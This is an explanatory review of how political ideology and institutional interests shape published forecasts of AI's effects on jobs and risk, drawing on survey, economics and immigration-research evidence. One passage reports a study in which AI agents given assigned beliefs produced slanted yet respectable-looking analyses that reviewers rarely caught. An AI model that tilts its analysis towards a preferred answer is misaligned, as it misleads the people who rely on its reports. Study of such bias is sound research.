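# How institutional and political ideology shapes published forecasts of AI risk and impact

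## What it means for ideology to shape a forecast

Governments, companies, think tanks, trade unions, religious bodies and academics all publish forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect jobs, society and human survival. The forecasts differ widely, and a reader who knows a publisher's politics or business can sometimes guess its conclusion. Researchers who study ideology and forecasting want to know how often such guesses are right, and why.

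*The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025) forecasts that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million US jobs within ten years. The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders commissioned the report from the minority staff of the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee. *Employment Projections* (2026), from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a government statistics agency, forecasts that the US economy will add 5.9 million jobs between 2025 and 2035.

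Politics could explain the gap. The Sanders report calls for a robot tax, a 32-hour work week and stronger unions, and a very large number helps that case. But the two figures also measure different things. The Senate staff estimated how many existing jobs AI could replace, while the Bureau projected that the total number of jobs would grow from 170.3 million to 176.2 million. The two figures could both come true if the economy created somewhat over 100 million new jobs in the same decade, though that would be extraordinary.

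### The terms

A *forecast* is a statement about what will happen by some date, or how probable it is. A *risk assessment* covers which harms are possible, how likely and severe they are, and which deserve attention first. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) defines risks as possible threats to things that people value. By that definition, two people could agree on every probability and still rank the risks differently, because one cares most about wages and the other about privacy. Their values would shape their assessments without either person making a mistake.

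*Ideology* here means a connected set of political and moral beliefs about how society works and should be run. An *institutional interest* is what an organisation stands to gain or lose, in money, influence or members, if people believe a forecast. A *worldview* is a set of broad assumptions about how the world changes, such as "change is usually slow", and it need not be political. These are easy to confuse. *Don't Panic* (Higgins, 2026), a paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, calls fears of AI job losses "probably overblown", arguing that economies adapted to earlier technologies and will adapt again. That expectation is a worldview, which someone who dislikes free markets could also hold, but the belief that governments should therefore leave AI alone is ideology.

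A *superforecaster* is a generalist with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions. Much of the argument about AI concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. Language models largely drafted *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), and its human authors checked it. The review notes that superforecasters lack expertise in AI and AI researchers lack expertise in forecasting. No evidence shows which group's judgement of AGI deserves more weight.

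*Motivated reasoning* is weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one already wants. *Bayesian updating*, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, is the benchmark against which *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (2021), an economics paper, defines it. Suppose a reader gives probability $\pi$ to the claim that AI will cut total employment, and then comes across a study that supports the claim. Suppose also that such a study would appear 80% of the time if the claim were true and 30% of the time if it were false. The rule gives

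$$P(\text{claim} \mid \text{study}) = \frac{0.8\,\pi}{0.8\,\pi + 0.3\,(1-\pi)}.$$

After reading the same study, a reader who started at 20% should move to 40%, and one who started at 80% should move to 91%. Both have reasoned perfectly, yet they are still 51 points apart. So a gap between two people's conclusions is not by itself a sign of motivated reasoning. The sign is an update larger or smaller than the evidence justifies. In the paper's model, a motivated reasoner gives up some accuracy for the pleasure of holding a welcome belief, and so ends up closer to that belief than the evidence allows.

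*Motivated forecasting* is publishing a forecast that is shifted, knowingly or not, towards the answer its maker or publisher wants. It can happen even when everyone reasons well. A department of careful economists will leave a slanted public record if a manager withholds their unwelcome findings.

### Where belief can enter

Beliefs can affect a published forecast through the choice of people, question, and method, and through decisions about what to publish and emphasize.

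Ideology can first affect a forecast through the choice of who makes it. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 replies, a response rate of about 4%. They assume some self-selection, because researchers who like answering such questions are unlikely to represent the field perfectly. An institute that hires its own economists has far more control over who answers than a survey team does.

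A survey's choice of question can affect its results as much as its choice of respondents. O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what worried them most about AI, and about 3% named existential risk (the danger of human extinction, or of a collapse from which humanity does not recover). They criticise an earlier survey, from an organisation focused on existential risk, for asking researchers to put a probability on extinction or something comparably bad. Each question makes a certain kind of headline more likely. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% but worries most about fraud would seem worried about extinction in the earlier survey but not in the later one.

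Small changes in a question's wording can also change the forecast substantially. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year gap is reasonable, since full automation also requires employers to adopt the machines. An organisation can also ask about a different period. *AI and the Labor Market*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, examines what AI has done to American employment so far. The institute finds no harm, but concedes that this does not guarantee the future.

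Ideology's influence on method is harder for an outsider to see. The estimates in the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) of how much AI will add to US or world output range from about 1% to more than 45%. Nearly all of them rest on the assumption that AI can replace only part of human labour. The Council, which advises the US president, mostly left AGI out of its analysis and relied on history, in which disruptive technologies eventually raised employment. Yet it also says this pattern might fail if AI can work as independently as people do, so its choice of scope sets aside one of the main exceptions to its conclusion. Economists have respectable reasons to avoid a scenario with no data behind it, but the choice also suits an administration that is promoting American dominance in AI. Readers can't tell from the paper alone which reason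 carried more weight.

The Sanders figure depends on a different choice, which is how to assume employers will behave. The Senate HELP Committee minority staff asked ChatGPT to go through federal job descriptions and predict which tasks AI and automation could perform. This measures *task exposure*, an estimate of how many of a job's tasks AI could do, which forecasters often turn into a count of jobs "at risk". Turning it into a count of lost jobs requires the assumption about employers. The staff describe their number as one possible future, in which corporations push ahead aggressively. A person's politics could easily affect how likely that future seems.

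Ideology can also affect which findings are published. Citing four anonymous sources, WIRED reported that OpenAI had grown hesitant to release research on AI's economic harms, in a passage reproduced in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI in a Bad Light*, Tom Cunningham, a researcher who left, told colleagues that the team was functioning as the company's advocacy arm. If the allegation is true, outsiders would struggle to detect the effect, because every paper that did appear might be sound. It is easier to check what a published report emphasizes. The Sanders report has "Could Destroy Nearly 100 Million U.S Jobs" in its title and admits in the body that "no one knows exactly what will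 happen".

### Why a matching affiliation does not prove bias

If staff at AI companies expect AGI sooner than everyone else does, the companies' interests may have biased their judgement, but at least three other explanations could also account for the difference.

People may have joined an AI company because of what they already believed. Someone who expects AGI within five years has a strong reason to work at a company that is building it, and someone who thinks the idea is nonsense has a reason to stay away. This is a *selection effect*, a difference between groups that arises from who joined or was sampled rather than from what membership did to them. It would mean that employees did not bend their views to suit their employer, but it would not make their consensus more informative, because a hundred colleagues recruited partly for sharing a belief do not provide a hundred independent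 confirmations of it.

People inside AI companies may also know more than outsiders. According to Sarma and colleagues, the best data on how far AI is speeding up AI research sits inside the companies, in productivity figures and records of code changes. The people with the best view also have the largest stakes, so an outsider can't tell from job titles whether a forecast reflects information or interest. Drawing on the sociology of technology, O'Donovan and colleagues write that those closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step removed. If that holds for AI, inside knowledge would not by itself explain a very confident forecast.

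The groups may instead be predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it spreads into ordinary products, and when the economy measurably changes. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right.

Sarma and colleagues also report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. Definitions, information and employer can't explain that disagreement, but worldview or ideology might.

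### Evidence that could tell the explanations apart

One way to test whether ideology shapes forecasts is to give analysts with different politics the same data and fix in advance the quantity they must estimate. If their estimates still differ, the cause can't be better information or a different definition of the outcome. It could still be an honest difference in starting beliefs, since two analysts who start at 20% and 80% can both reason well from the same data and still disagree.

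Recording an analyst's probability before a result is known lets a researcher check whether the analyst then updated as much as the evidence warranted, and whether they responded less to unwelcome findings than to welcome ones. Asking recruits for their forecasts before they join an organisation, and again a few years later, would separate selection from influence, because a recruit who already expected AGI by 2030 before joining did not get that view from the employer.

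*The Fake News Effect* (2020) describes an experimental design that tests for motive more directly. Each participant first gives a median estimate, a number they think the truth is equally likely to be above or below. They then see a message that the truth is higher or lower than their estimate, and judge whether the message is reliable. The participant considers both messages equally plausible, so a Bayesian would trust them equally. Someone who trusts "higher" more than "lower" reveals which answer they would prefer. The design also rules out some ordinary errors as explanations, such as a general tendency to favour one's existing beliefs. It could easily be applied to AI. Researchers could ask a union economist and a company economist for their median estimates of jobs lost by 2035, then compare how much each trusts a message that the true number is higher with one that it is lower.

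If a company's researchers give a gloomier forecast anonymously than under their own names, the likely cause is pressure or interest, since their private opinion hasn't changed. Comparing anonymous and public answers won't detect sincere bias, because people who have persuaded themselves give the same answer in both settings.

When outcomes are known, comparing forecasts with them is the most convincing test. A single miss shows little, but a group that errs in the direction that suits it on question after question has a problem that selection can't excuse.

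### How much a factor explains

Studies of ideology and forecasting often report that political views are a "statistically significant" predictor of people's answers. This means only that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference between groups. *Variance explained* is the share of the variation in people's answers that a factor statistically accounts for, and it can be tiny even when the result is highly significant.

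Here is an invented example. A hundred progressives and a hundred conservatives estimate what percentage of today's jobs AI will eliminate by 2035. The progressives average 46, the conservatives 40, and within each camp the answers spread widely, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Chance would produce a six-point gap less than one time in a hundred, so the result is significant. Each camp's average lies 3 points from the overall average of 43, so the variance explained is

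$$\frac{3^2}{3^2 + 15^2} = \frac{9}{234} \approx 4\%.$$

The other 96% of the variance is within the two camps. If one progressive and one conservative were picked at random, guessing that the progressive gave the higher number would be right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. In a larger sample, with ten thousand people on each side, a gap of a single point would be highly significant but would explain only about 0.1% of the variance.

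Ideology can be a good guide to what an organisation publishes even when it says little about what any one person thinks, because averaging many people's estimates cancels out individual differences. If two think tanks, one staffed from each camp, each published the mean estimate of a hundred staff, the progressive one would report the higher number almost every time.

### Most of the forecasts have no score yet

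Comparing forecasts with outcomes would settle many of these arguments, but nobody can do that yet for most long-run AI forecasts. The Senate staff's ten-year window and the Bureau's projection both run to 2035. Even present-day effects are hard to measure. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, lasting effects of language models would likely take years to show up in data on employment, output or productivity, and results can depend on which measure of AI use a researcher picks.

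Forecasts of AGI are even harder to assess. Sarma and colleagues note that no forecasts of its arrival have resolved, and that accuracy on short-term, well-specified questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones. They cite an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had already failed. A correct forecast of human extinction could never be confirmed, because no one would be alive to check it.

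Forecasts can also change what they predict. Optimistic ones attract money and talent, which may speed the technology up. A warning of mass unemployment might prompt laws that prevent it, and the forecaster would then look wrong even though the warning had helped.

When one institution puts a risk at 5% and another at 50%, at least one is badly off, but the gap does not show which. The higher number could come from alarmism and the lower from complacency, or both could come from honest people with different starting points. Averaging the two assumes that their errors are about equal and opposite, which is a claim about bias that nobody has tested. Agreement between forecasts would not show that they are right either, because forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, and Sarma and colleagues warn that they can all be wrong in the same direction.

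## Evidence from immigration research, economics and political forecasting

Nobody can yet check most long-run AI forecasts, so the best evidence on how ideology affects expert conclusions comes from older subjects with more data. Researchers have given experts with different politics the same dataset to analyse, and have compared two decades of political predictions with events. The effects of ideology are mostly smaller than a cynic would expect, and the best-known recent result is disputed.

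### One dataset, 71 teams

Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, asked 73 teams of social scientists to test whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Every team received the same immigration figures for 31 countries and the same international survey, which asks people whether government should provide things like health care, housing and pensions. Before seeing any data, the researchers said whether their own country should relax or tighten its immigration laws. The teams reproduced an earlier study that had found no effect, then designed their own analyses and submitted their plans before running them. All of the researchers would be co-authors of the paper whatever their results, which removed the usual career incentive to find something dramatic.

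The 71 teams that produced numerical results submitted 1,253 estimates. About a quarter were significantly negative, 17% were significantly positive, and the rest were indistinguishable from zero. Breznau and colleagues found no sign that researchers' preferences had shaped their results. Researchers' characteristics, including their expertise and attitudes to immigration, accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the estimates. Even with the teams' recorded modelling decisions included, 95.2% of the variance remained unexplained.

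Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed the same estimates and reached a different conclusion. They classified a team as pro-immigration if more than half its members strongly favoured looser laws, and generally as anti-immigration if at least one member strongly favoured tougher ones. A positive estimate means that more immigration is associated with more support for social programmes.

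| Type of team | Teams | Average estimate | Adjusted difference from moderate teams | Average peer rating of methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-immigration | 31 | 0.014 | +0.027 | −0.33 |
| Moderate | 31 | −0.008 | n/a | 0.35 |
| Anti-immigration | 9 | −0.019 | −0.057 | 0.03 |

The raw gap between the estimates of pro- and anti-immigration teams is 0.033. It grows to 0.085 (p = 0.008) once Borjas and Breznau adjust for each team's size, academic disciplines, statistical skill and experience with the topic. A gap that size would move a team from the 16th percentile of the adjusted estimates to the 63rd. Borjas and Breznau interpret the estimates as the change in the probability of supporting social programmes for each extra percentage point of immigrants, which would make 0.085 an enormous effect. But Breznau and colleagues had described the same estimates as standardised, meaning in standard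 deviations, so the practical difference may be much smaller. The regression that produced the 0.085 gap, which includes ideology and all the adjustments, explains only about 7% of the variance.

### How the model choices produced the gap

Borjas and Breznau argue that the 2022 analysis missed the effect because it controlled for the teams' modelling decisions. If pro-immigration researchers tended to pick a measure of immigration that gave higher estimates, for example, their ideology would affect the results through that choice. Comparing them only with researchers who picked the same measure would then hide the effect.

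They traced most of the gap to five decisions:

- whether to combine the survey questions into a single score;
- whether to measure immigration as a share of the population or as a yearly flow;
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for differences between countries and years;
- whether to include every available country;
- whether to include the 2016 survey.

The teams used 58 combinations of these choices. Borjas and Breznau averaged the estimates from each combination and checked which teams had used it. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest averages, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest. The five choices account for 68% of the adjusted gap, or 54% with a different measure of a team's ideology. The analysis is somewhat circular because, with 58 combinations and 71 teams, a few combinations probably had only one or two users,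 whose own results would largely determine the average.

This can happen without dishonesty. Borjas and Breznau suggest that researchers with limited time may stop searching once they find a result that looks appealing and makes a good story. Other participants, who saw a description of each model but not its results, rated the methods of both ideological camps lower than those of the moderates. The ideological teams may have done worse work, or the reviewers may have preferred conventional models.

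The researchers had also said beforehand whether they expected immigration to reduce support for social programmes. In *Supplementary Materials for Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026), Borjas and Breznau report that this expectation had almost no correlation with researchers' views on immigration law (−0.08) and did not predict their estimates. So if the ideology effect is real, it is hard to attribute to honest differences in starting beliefs and looks more like motivated reasoning.

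### The dispute over the result

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the published numbers but argue that they depend on a coding error. The regression adjusts separately for each category of academic discipline. If a category contains only one team, the adjustment absorbs that team's result, and the team no longer affects the estimate of ideology. This excluded four teams, with 80 estimates between them, whose results ran against the ideology hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl recoded the categories to include those teams, the effect was no longer significant. It also disappeared when they used the outcome measure and weights from the 2022 paper.

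Stats and Society's *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* describes a broader objection from the same comment, that the link between ideology and results appears only after adjusting for discipline. Auspurg and Brüderl warn that when an association is near zero before adjustment and significant after it, the model is often wrong, unless there is a good theoretical reason for the adjustment. Borjas and Breznau's reason is that disciplines train people in different methods and may also differ in their politics. That makes discipline sensible to adjust for, but it doesn't explain why ignoring it should hide an ideology effect.

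Both sides ran many robustness checks. Borjas and Breznau estimated 883 versions of their regression and found an effect with p below 0.10 in 88% of them. Auspurg and Brüderl estimated 84 versions and found such an effect in three, all of which were Borjas and Breznau's preferred model or close variants of it. As in the original experiment, teams analysed the same data and each found support for its position.

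In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau say the claim of a coding error is false and no correction is needed. *The new rule in economics*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Statmodeling, mocks a table in that reply for giving a significance star to any result with p below 0.20. Gelman does not think a result should count as zero just because it misses a threshold, but he would have preferred Borjas and Breznau to say openly that their data are noisy.

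The raw gap is small and in the expected direction, while the large gap depends on a contested adjustment. But with only nine anti-immigration teams, the lack of a significant effect is weak evidence that there is none.

### AI agents with assigned beliefs

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, avoided the shortage of anti-immigration researchers by giving the task to AI agents. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in a short paragraph describing their beliefs. Twenty were pro-immigration and twenty anti-immigration. Each was told to analyse the data rigorously, fitted 100 models over ten rounds, and chose one to report.

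The pro-immigration agents reported estimates that were 0.020 higher on average. That is 72% of the 0.028 gap that Miao and colleagues calculated for 42 of the human teams, although the human figure comes from the disputed data. A gap of 0.008 remained even when the data were scrambled so that immigration had no real connection with attitudes. Fixing in advance exactly which quantity the agents had to estimate did little to narrow the gap.

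The logs contain the intermediate steps that the human experiment never recorded. The two groups' results were nearly identical in the first round. They diverged as the agents decided what to try next, and the gap widened again when each agent picked its final model. At one point two agents with opposite beliefs got similar small negative estimates and responded differently, each in a way a competent analyst could defend. The anti-immigration agent took its estimate as evidence that immigration lowers support, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted its estimate and added more controls.

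Miao and colleagues found similar splits on three other questions, including whether coffee is good for health. Across all four, an AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of 160 reports, and most human reviewers agreed in 31 of the 40 cases they checked. A reader of the reports would have had little chance of spotting the slant. The study shows that a belief alone is enough to slant respectable work, but it doesn't prove that human researchers behave the same way, because an agent that has been told what to believe may just be playing a part. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, which any think tank could afford.

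### Economists' judgements and estimates

Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said?*, tested whether economists judge a claim by its author. They asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how much they agreed with statements by prominent economists, and secretly randomised the name attached to each statement. Some participants saw a mainstream economist's name, others saw the name of a less mainstream figure with a different ideology, and a third group saw no name.

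Participants agreed significantly less with a statement when the name attached to it changed from a mainstream figure to a less mainstream one. Yet 82% of participants had said that a statement should be judged by its content alone, not its author's views, according to a summary quoted in Tax Research's *The economic mainstream is biased* (2019).

Agreement can drop without bias when an author's name is removed or changed, because the name can be evidence that a claim is reliable. Someone who knows little about trade policy is right to give more weight to a claim from an economist with a good record. If participants had used names this way, they should have felt less sure when the name was removed, and agreement should have dropped more among non-experts than experts. But Javdani and Chang found that removing or changing the name had no effect on participants' confidence and reduced agreement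 about equally among experts and non-experts. The size of the drop varied with participants' own politics, which fits ideological bias, although left-wing and right-wing economists might also sincerely disagree about which authors are reliable.

Economists might be more careful when publishing an estimate than when agreeing with a statement. In *Political Language in Economics*, Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024) examined whether economists' published estimates were related to their politics. They trained a machine-learning model to predict some economists' observed political behaviour from phrases in their academic articles, then used it to estimate the partisanship of the rest. An earlier version by Jelveh and colleagues (2022) reports that economists sort into research fields by predicted partisanship, which is a selection effect. But partisanship was also detectable among economists estimating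 the same quantity, and it correlated with their estimates.

Their example, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Political Language in Economics* (2024), concerns how strongly the income that people report responds to tax. Economists call this the elasticity of taxable income, $e$. In a standard formula, the top tax rate that raises the most revenue is

$$\tau = \frac{1}{1 + a\,e},$$

where $a$ describes how thinly incomes are spread at the top. If reported income barely responds to tax, $e$ is small and the best rate is high. Going from the most left-wing authors' estimate to the most right-wing authors' lowers the optimal rate from 84% to 58%. With $a = 1.5$, a common value for the United States, those rates correspond to elasticities of about 0.13 and 0.48.

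That difference would matter a great deal to a finance minister, but it is between the two ends of the political range, so two typical economists' estimates would be closer together. The cause of the correlation is also unclear. An economist's politics may have influenced the estimate, but someone who keeps finding that high taxes shrink the tax base might also become more conservative.

### Two decades of political forecasts

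The psychologist Philip Tetlock could check who was right, which was not possible in the immigration experiment or the research on economists. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected forecasts from hundreds of political experts over about two decades and compared them with what happened. The experts gave probabilities, often for whether something would rise, fall or stay the same. As a group, they did little better than someone who gave each outcome an equal chance, and worse than simple statistical rules that extended recent trends.

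Tetlock found that whether an expert was on the left or the right was a poor guide to accuracy, and that thinking style was a better one. He borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who explain most events with one big idea, and foxes, who combine many ideas and expect exceptions. Foxes were more accurate than hedgehogs, who were overconfident and did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own specialities.

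Ideology could still have affected the forecasts. Suppose a left-wing expert gives every privatisation an 80% chance of failing, a right-wing expert gives each one 20%, and half of them fail. Both experts have an average squared error of 0.34, compared with 0.25 for someone who says 50% every time. Their politics determine their predictions, but comparing their accuracy would show no difference between left and right.

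Tetlock also asked some experts in advance how much a given outcome would change their minds. When their predictions failed, they typically changed their minds less than they had said they would, and hedgehogs were the most stubborn. The experts said that they had been almost right, or that only their timing was off.

### What carries over to AI

The immigration teams had a fixed dataset and a precisely worded claim to test, but their estimates still fell on both sides of zero. Someone forecasting the arrival of AGI, or the number of jobs lost by 2035, has far less data. That leaves more room for ideology, but also for the ordinary differences in judgement that made up most of the spread in the immigration experiment. Two think tanks with opposed politics might publish very different AI forecasts even if politics influenced neither. If a study found that political ideology explained a few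 per cent of the variance in AI forecasts, that would be roughly in line with the immigration results.

Institutions could easily be more slanted than individual researchers. The immigration teams had little to gain from any particular answer, and the organisers included every result in the analysis. An AI company or a trade union has a stake in the answer and can withhold studies whose results it dislikes.

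AI is also newer than immigration as a party issue, so it is harder to say which answer each side wants. A left-wing economist might welcome a high estimate of job losses because it strengthens the case for unions, or might prefer a low one because talk of mass automation sounds like company marketing. The same problem can arise with immigration. A commenter on the Stats and Society post says some libertarians favour it partly because they hope it will weaken support for welfare programmes. Ideology could therefore strongly influence individual AI forecasts even if left-right labels predict them badly. Those labels may become better predictors if the parties settle into clear positions.

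Tetlock later studied superforecasters and co-authored a collaboration between AI sceptics and people worried about AI. His earlier results give some reason to look at forecasters' thinking style as well as their politics. They are a reason to be wary of anyone who is very confident in a big idea about AI, such as that machine intelligence will soon transform everything or that economies always adapt to new technology. But the results come from political questions that were resolved within years, and the trend-following rules that beat his experts would fail badly if AI broke the trend. AI forecasters will also be able to use the excuse about timing, for example by saying in 2031 that the AGI they predicted by 2030 is only a little late.

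## Political views and perceived AI risk among scientists, officials and the public

AI forecasters seldom report their politics. But several surveys have asked the same people about their political views and the harms and benefits they expect from AI, so researchers can measure the connection directly. The connection is weak among AI scientists and has changed over time among the American public. Party matters much more when people choose what to do about AI.

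### AI scientists

The most detailed survey of scientists is a doctoral dissertation from just before ChatGPT's release, *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022). In March and April 2022, Bao surveyed US-based researchers who had published AI papers between 2010 and 2020. About 8% of the 29,655 people contacted took part, and Bao analysed answers from 2,199 of them. Respondents rated how likely AI was to bring various benefits and harms on a scale from 1 to 7. They also rated their economic and social views separately on five-point scales from liberal to conservative.

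Bao then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of people who answer a set of questions in similar ways, and found five groups. "Sceptical" here means doubtful that AI is worth having, not doubtful that it is dangerous. Bao, Calice and Brossard published a journal version in 2025 that used a related method and found different group sizes, which O'Donovan and colleagues report. The journal figures better indicate how common each attitude is, but the conservatism averages are for the 2022 groups.

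| Group | Expected harms / benefits | Scientists (2025 version) | Public (2025 version) | Scientists (2022 version) | Economic conservatism (1–5) | Social conservatism (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | high / high | 40.9% | 21.2% | 41% | 2.65 | 2.18 |
| Supportive | low / high | 20.6% | 4.4% | 23% | 2.84 | 2.43 |
| Sceptical | high / low | 9.5% | 25.3% | 21% | 2.26 | 1.78 |
| Ambiguous | medium / medium | 28.8% | 45.9% | 9% | 2.69 | 2.26 |
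| Indifferent | low / low | 0.2% | 3.1% | 6% | 2.66 | 2.37 |

The sceptical group was the most liberal on both scales, but every group's average was left of the midpoint of 3, so the groups differed mostly in how liberal they were. The boundaries between groups are also fairly arbitrary, since the sceptical share fell by more than half between the two versions, which used the same survey.

Bao's regressions avoid this problem because they use each person's ratings and ignore the groups. The coefficients are standardised, so each gives the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay fixed. For expected harms, the coefficient was −0.07 for economic conservatism and −0.11 for social conservatism. For expected benefits, both were +0.10, and all four coefficients were statistically significant. A scientist at the conservative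 end of both scales would rate the harms about 0.8 points lower, out of 7, than an otherwise similar scientist at the liberal end. Few AI scientists are that conservative, so the typical difference between two colleagues is much smaller.

When Bao added a block of four measures of people's values, the variance explained rose by 4.6 percentage points for harms and 8.6 for benefits. Only two of the four measures are political, so the increase can't all be credited to politics. The other two are deference to scientists, measured by agreement that "scientists know best what is good for the public", and belief in science as the best source of knowledge. For benefits, belief in science had a coefficient of 0.22, more than twice that of either political scale.

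The coefficients allow a rough estimate for politics alone. The two political scales had a correlation of 0.51, so for harms their combined share is about

$$0.07^2 + 0.11^2 + 2(0.51)(0.07)(0.11) \approx 2.5\%.$$

The same calculation for benefits gives about 3%. It ignores any overlap between politics and the other predictors, but it suggests that ideology explains only a few per cent of the variance, much as it did in the immigration experiment. Bao's full models explained 10.2% of the variance for harms and 11.8% for benefits. Attention to political news predicted expected harms better than either political scale did (0.16), although it is hard to say whether following politics makes scientists worry about AI or worrying about AI leads them to follow politics.

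The choice of items could also have affected the result. The four harms in the final analysis were worse inequality, too much power for some people, threats to personal liberty, and job losses. Two of the four benefits were national security and help fighting terrorism. Bao chose items that came up often in the media, but a left-wing scientist might find most of those harms familiar and most of those benefits unappealing. If the harms had included AI-driven censorship of conservatives or defeat in an arms race with China, the slope might well have been flatter or even reversed.

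The sceptics' answers fit this suspicion. They expected about as much harm as the ambivalent group did but were more doubtful of the benefits, especially the two security benefits. Each one-point step towards conservatism lowered the odds of being sceptical rather than ambivalent by 25% on economic issues and 28% on social issues. Political views did not reliably distinguish supporters from the ambivalent group.

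### The public

According to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), Republicans had been more likely than Democrats since 2021 to feel more concerned than excited about AI. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats felt this way. By June 2025, the figures were 50% and 51%, as Republican concern had fallen while Democratic concern, at 31% in 2021, had kept rising. The higher Republican concern in earlier years suggests that being liberal does not generally make people more afraid of AI.

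Tech Brew (2025) lists three other polls that found similar agreement between the parties. Concern had not faded by June 2026, when Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned.

Pew's figures don't show why the shift happened. Voters may have been following their leaders, since Republicans grew less concerned as a Republican administration began promoting AI. Democrats may have grown more concerned for the same reason. If so, the link between party and concern depends on when it is measured, and a forecaster's party might have helped predict their level of concern in 2023 but not in 2025.

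AI also looks much less political than climate change. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compares US adults' views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general, using a panel surveyed between 2023 and 2025. Respondents rated each group on credibility, prudence, lack of bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefit to society. They viewed AI scientists most negatively, mainly because they thought these scientists' work was causing unintended consequences. But respondents' ideology and media habits predicted their views of AI scientists far less well than their views of the other two groups. So people can distrust a field strongly without dividing along party lines. The survey measured opinions of scientists, though, and someone can trust AI researchers and still expect AI to do great damage.

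In October 2025, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison surveyed 2,519 US adults and likewise concluded that AI was not a polarised issue. Their report, *AI Topline* (2026), did find a partisan difference in whether people trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. Views on AI could eventually divide along party lines too if scientists became the main people warning about it.

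One large study, however, found that beliefs about AI's economic effects lined up with existing party divisions, according to Dolan (2026) in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*. Sophie Borwein and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada on how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs, and sorted them into four types by their answers. Some expected AI to help workers and lower prices, while others expected companies to use it to replace workers and save money. Dolan gives no figures for how closely these beliefs followed party lines, so the pattern could be strong or weak.

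The studies may disagree because their questions differed. Pew asked how people felt about AI overall, so someone worried about jobs and someone worried about children's schooling could both answer "more concerned than excited." Borwein and colleagues asked who would gain and who would lose. Political parties have long taken positions on that question, so partisan differences are more likely to appear in the answers. Forecasts of wages and employment might therefore follow party lines more closely than general unease about AI does.

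### Choosing a remedy

One hypothesis is that people's politics predicts which AI policies they prefer better than it predicts how much harm they expect from AI. The best available test is a study of elected officials in US counties, cities and townships. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 of them in 2022 and 504 in 2023. The officials said what effects they expected from AI between 2025 and 2050, and which federal policies they thought would benefit the country.

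Hatz and colleagues found a significant party difference on two of 17 questions about effects and on 13 of 15 specific policies. The table shows some of the estimated gaps on a scale from −2 to 2, adjusted for age, education, gender and other factors. A negative number means that Republicans expected a worse outcome or supported a policy less. The published coefficients cover half the distance between the parties, with independents in the middle, so they are doubled here. The gaps are for 2022 only, because the model allowed them to change in 2023.

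| Question | Republican minus Democrat |
|---|---|
| AI's effect on quality of life | −0.32 |
| AI's effect on physical health | −0.36 |
| Rules to make deployed AI safe, robust and fair | −0.61 |
| Government regulation of AI in general | −0.73 |
| Bias audits for AI used in hiring | −0.77 |
| Higher corporate income taxes | −1.32 |
| Universal basic income | −1.72 |

Some of this gap has little to do with AI. A Republican who opposed higher corporate taxes in 2015 would probably also oppose them as a response to AI. Rules written specifically for AI are a fairer test, and the gap on those is still about twice as large as the gap on quality of life or health.

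On those two effects, Republicans were slightly more pessimistic than Democrats but wanted less regulation. That is hard to explain if people first estimate the harm and then choose a remedy in proportion to it. The Republicans' pessimism also contrasts with Bao's survey, in which the more conservative scientists expected less harm.

The contrast between two questions out of 17 and 13 out of 15 is probably somewhat exaggerated. Officials could answer "I don't know" to many of the questions about effects but not to the policy questions, and Hatz and colleagues counted those answers as neutral, which may have hidden some disagreement. When they instead treated those answers as missing and estimated them statistically, 21 more results became significant across the whole analysis, though these may not all involve party. On the other hand, each official saw only a third of the policy questions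 but at least half of those about effects, so the policy estimates rested on fewer answers, which should have made party differences harder to detect.

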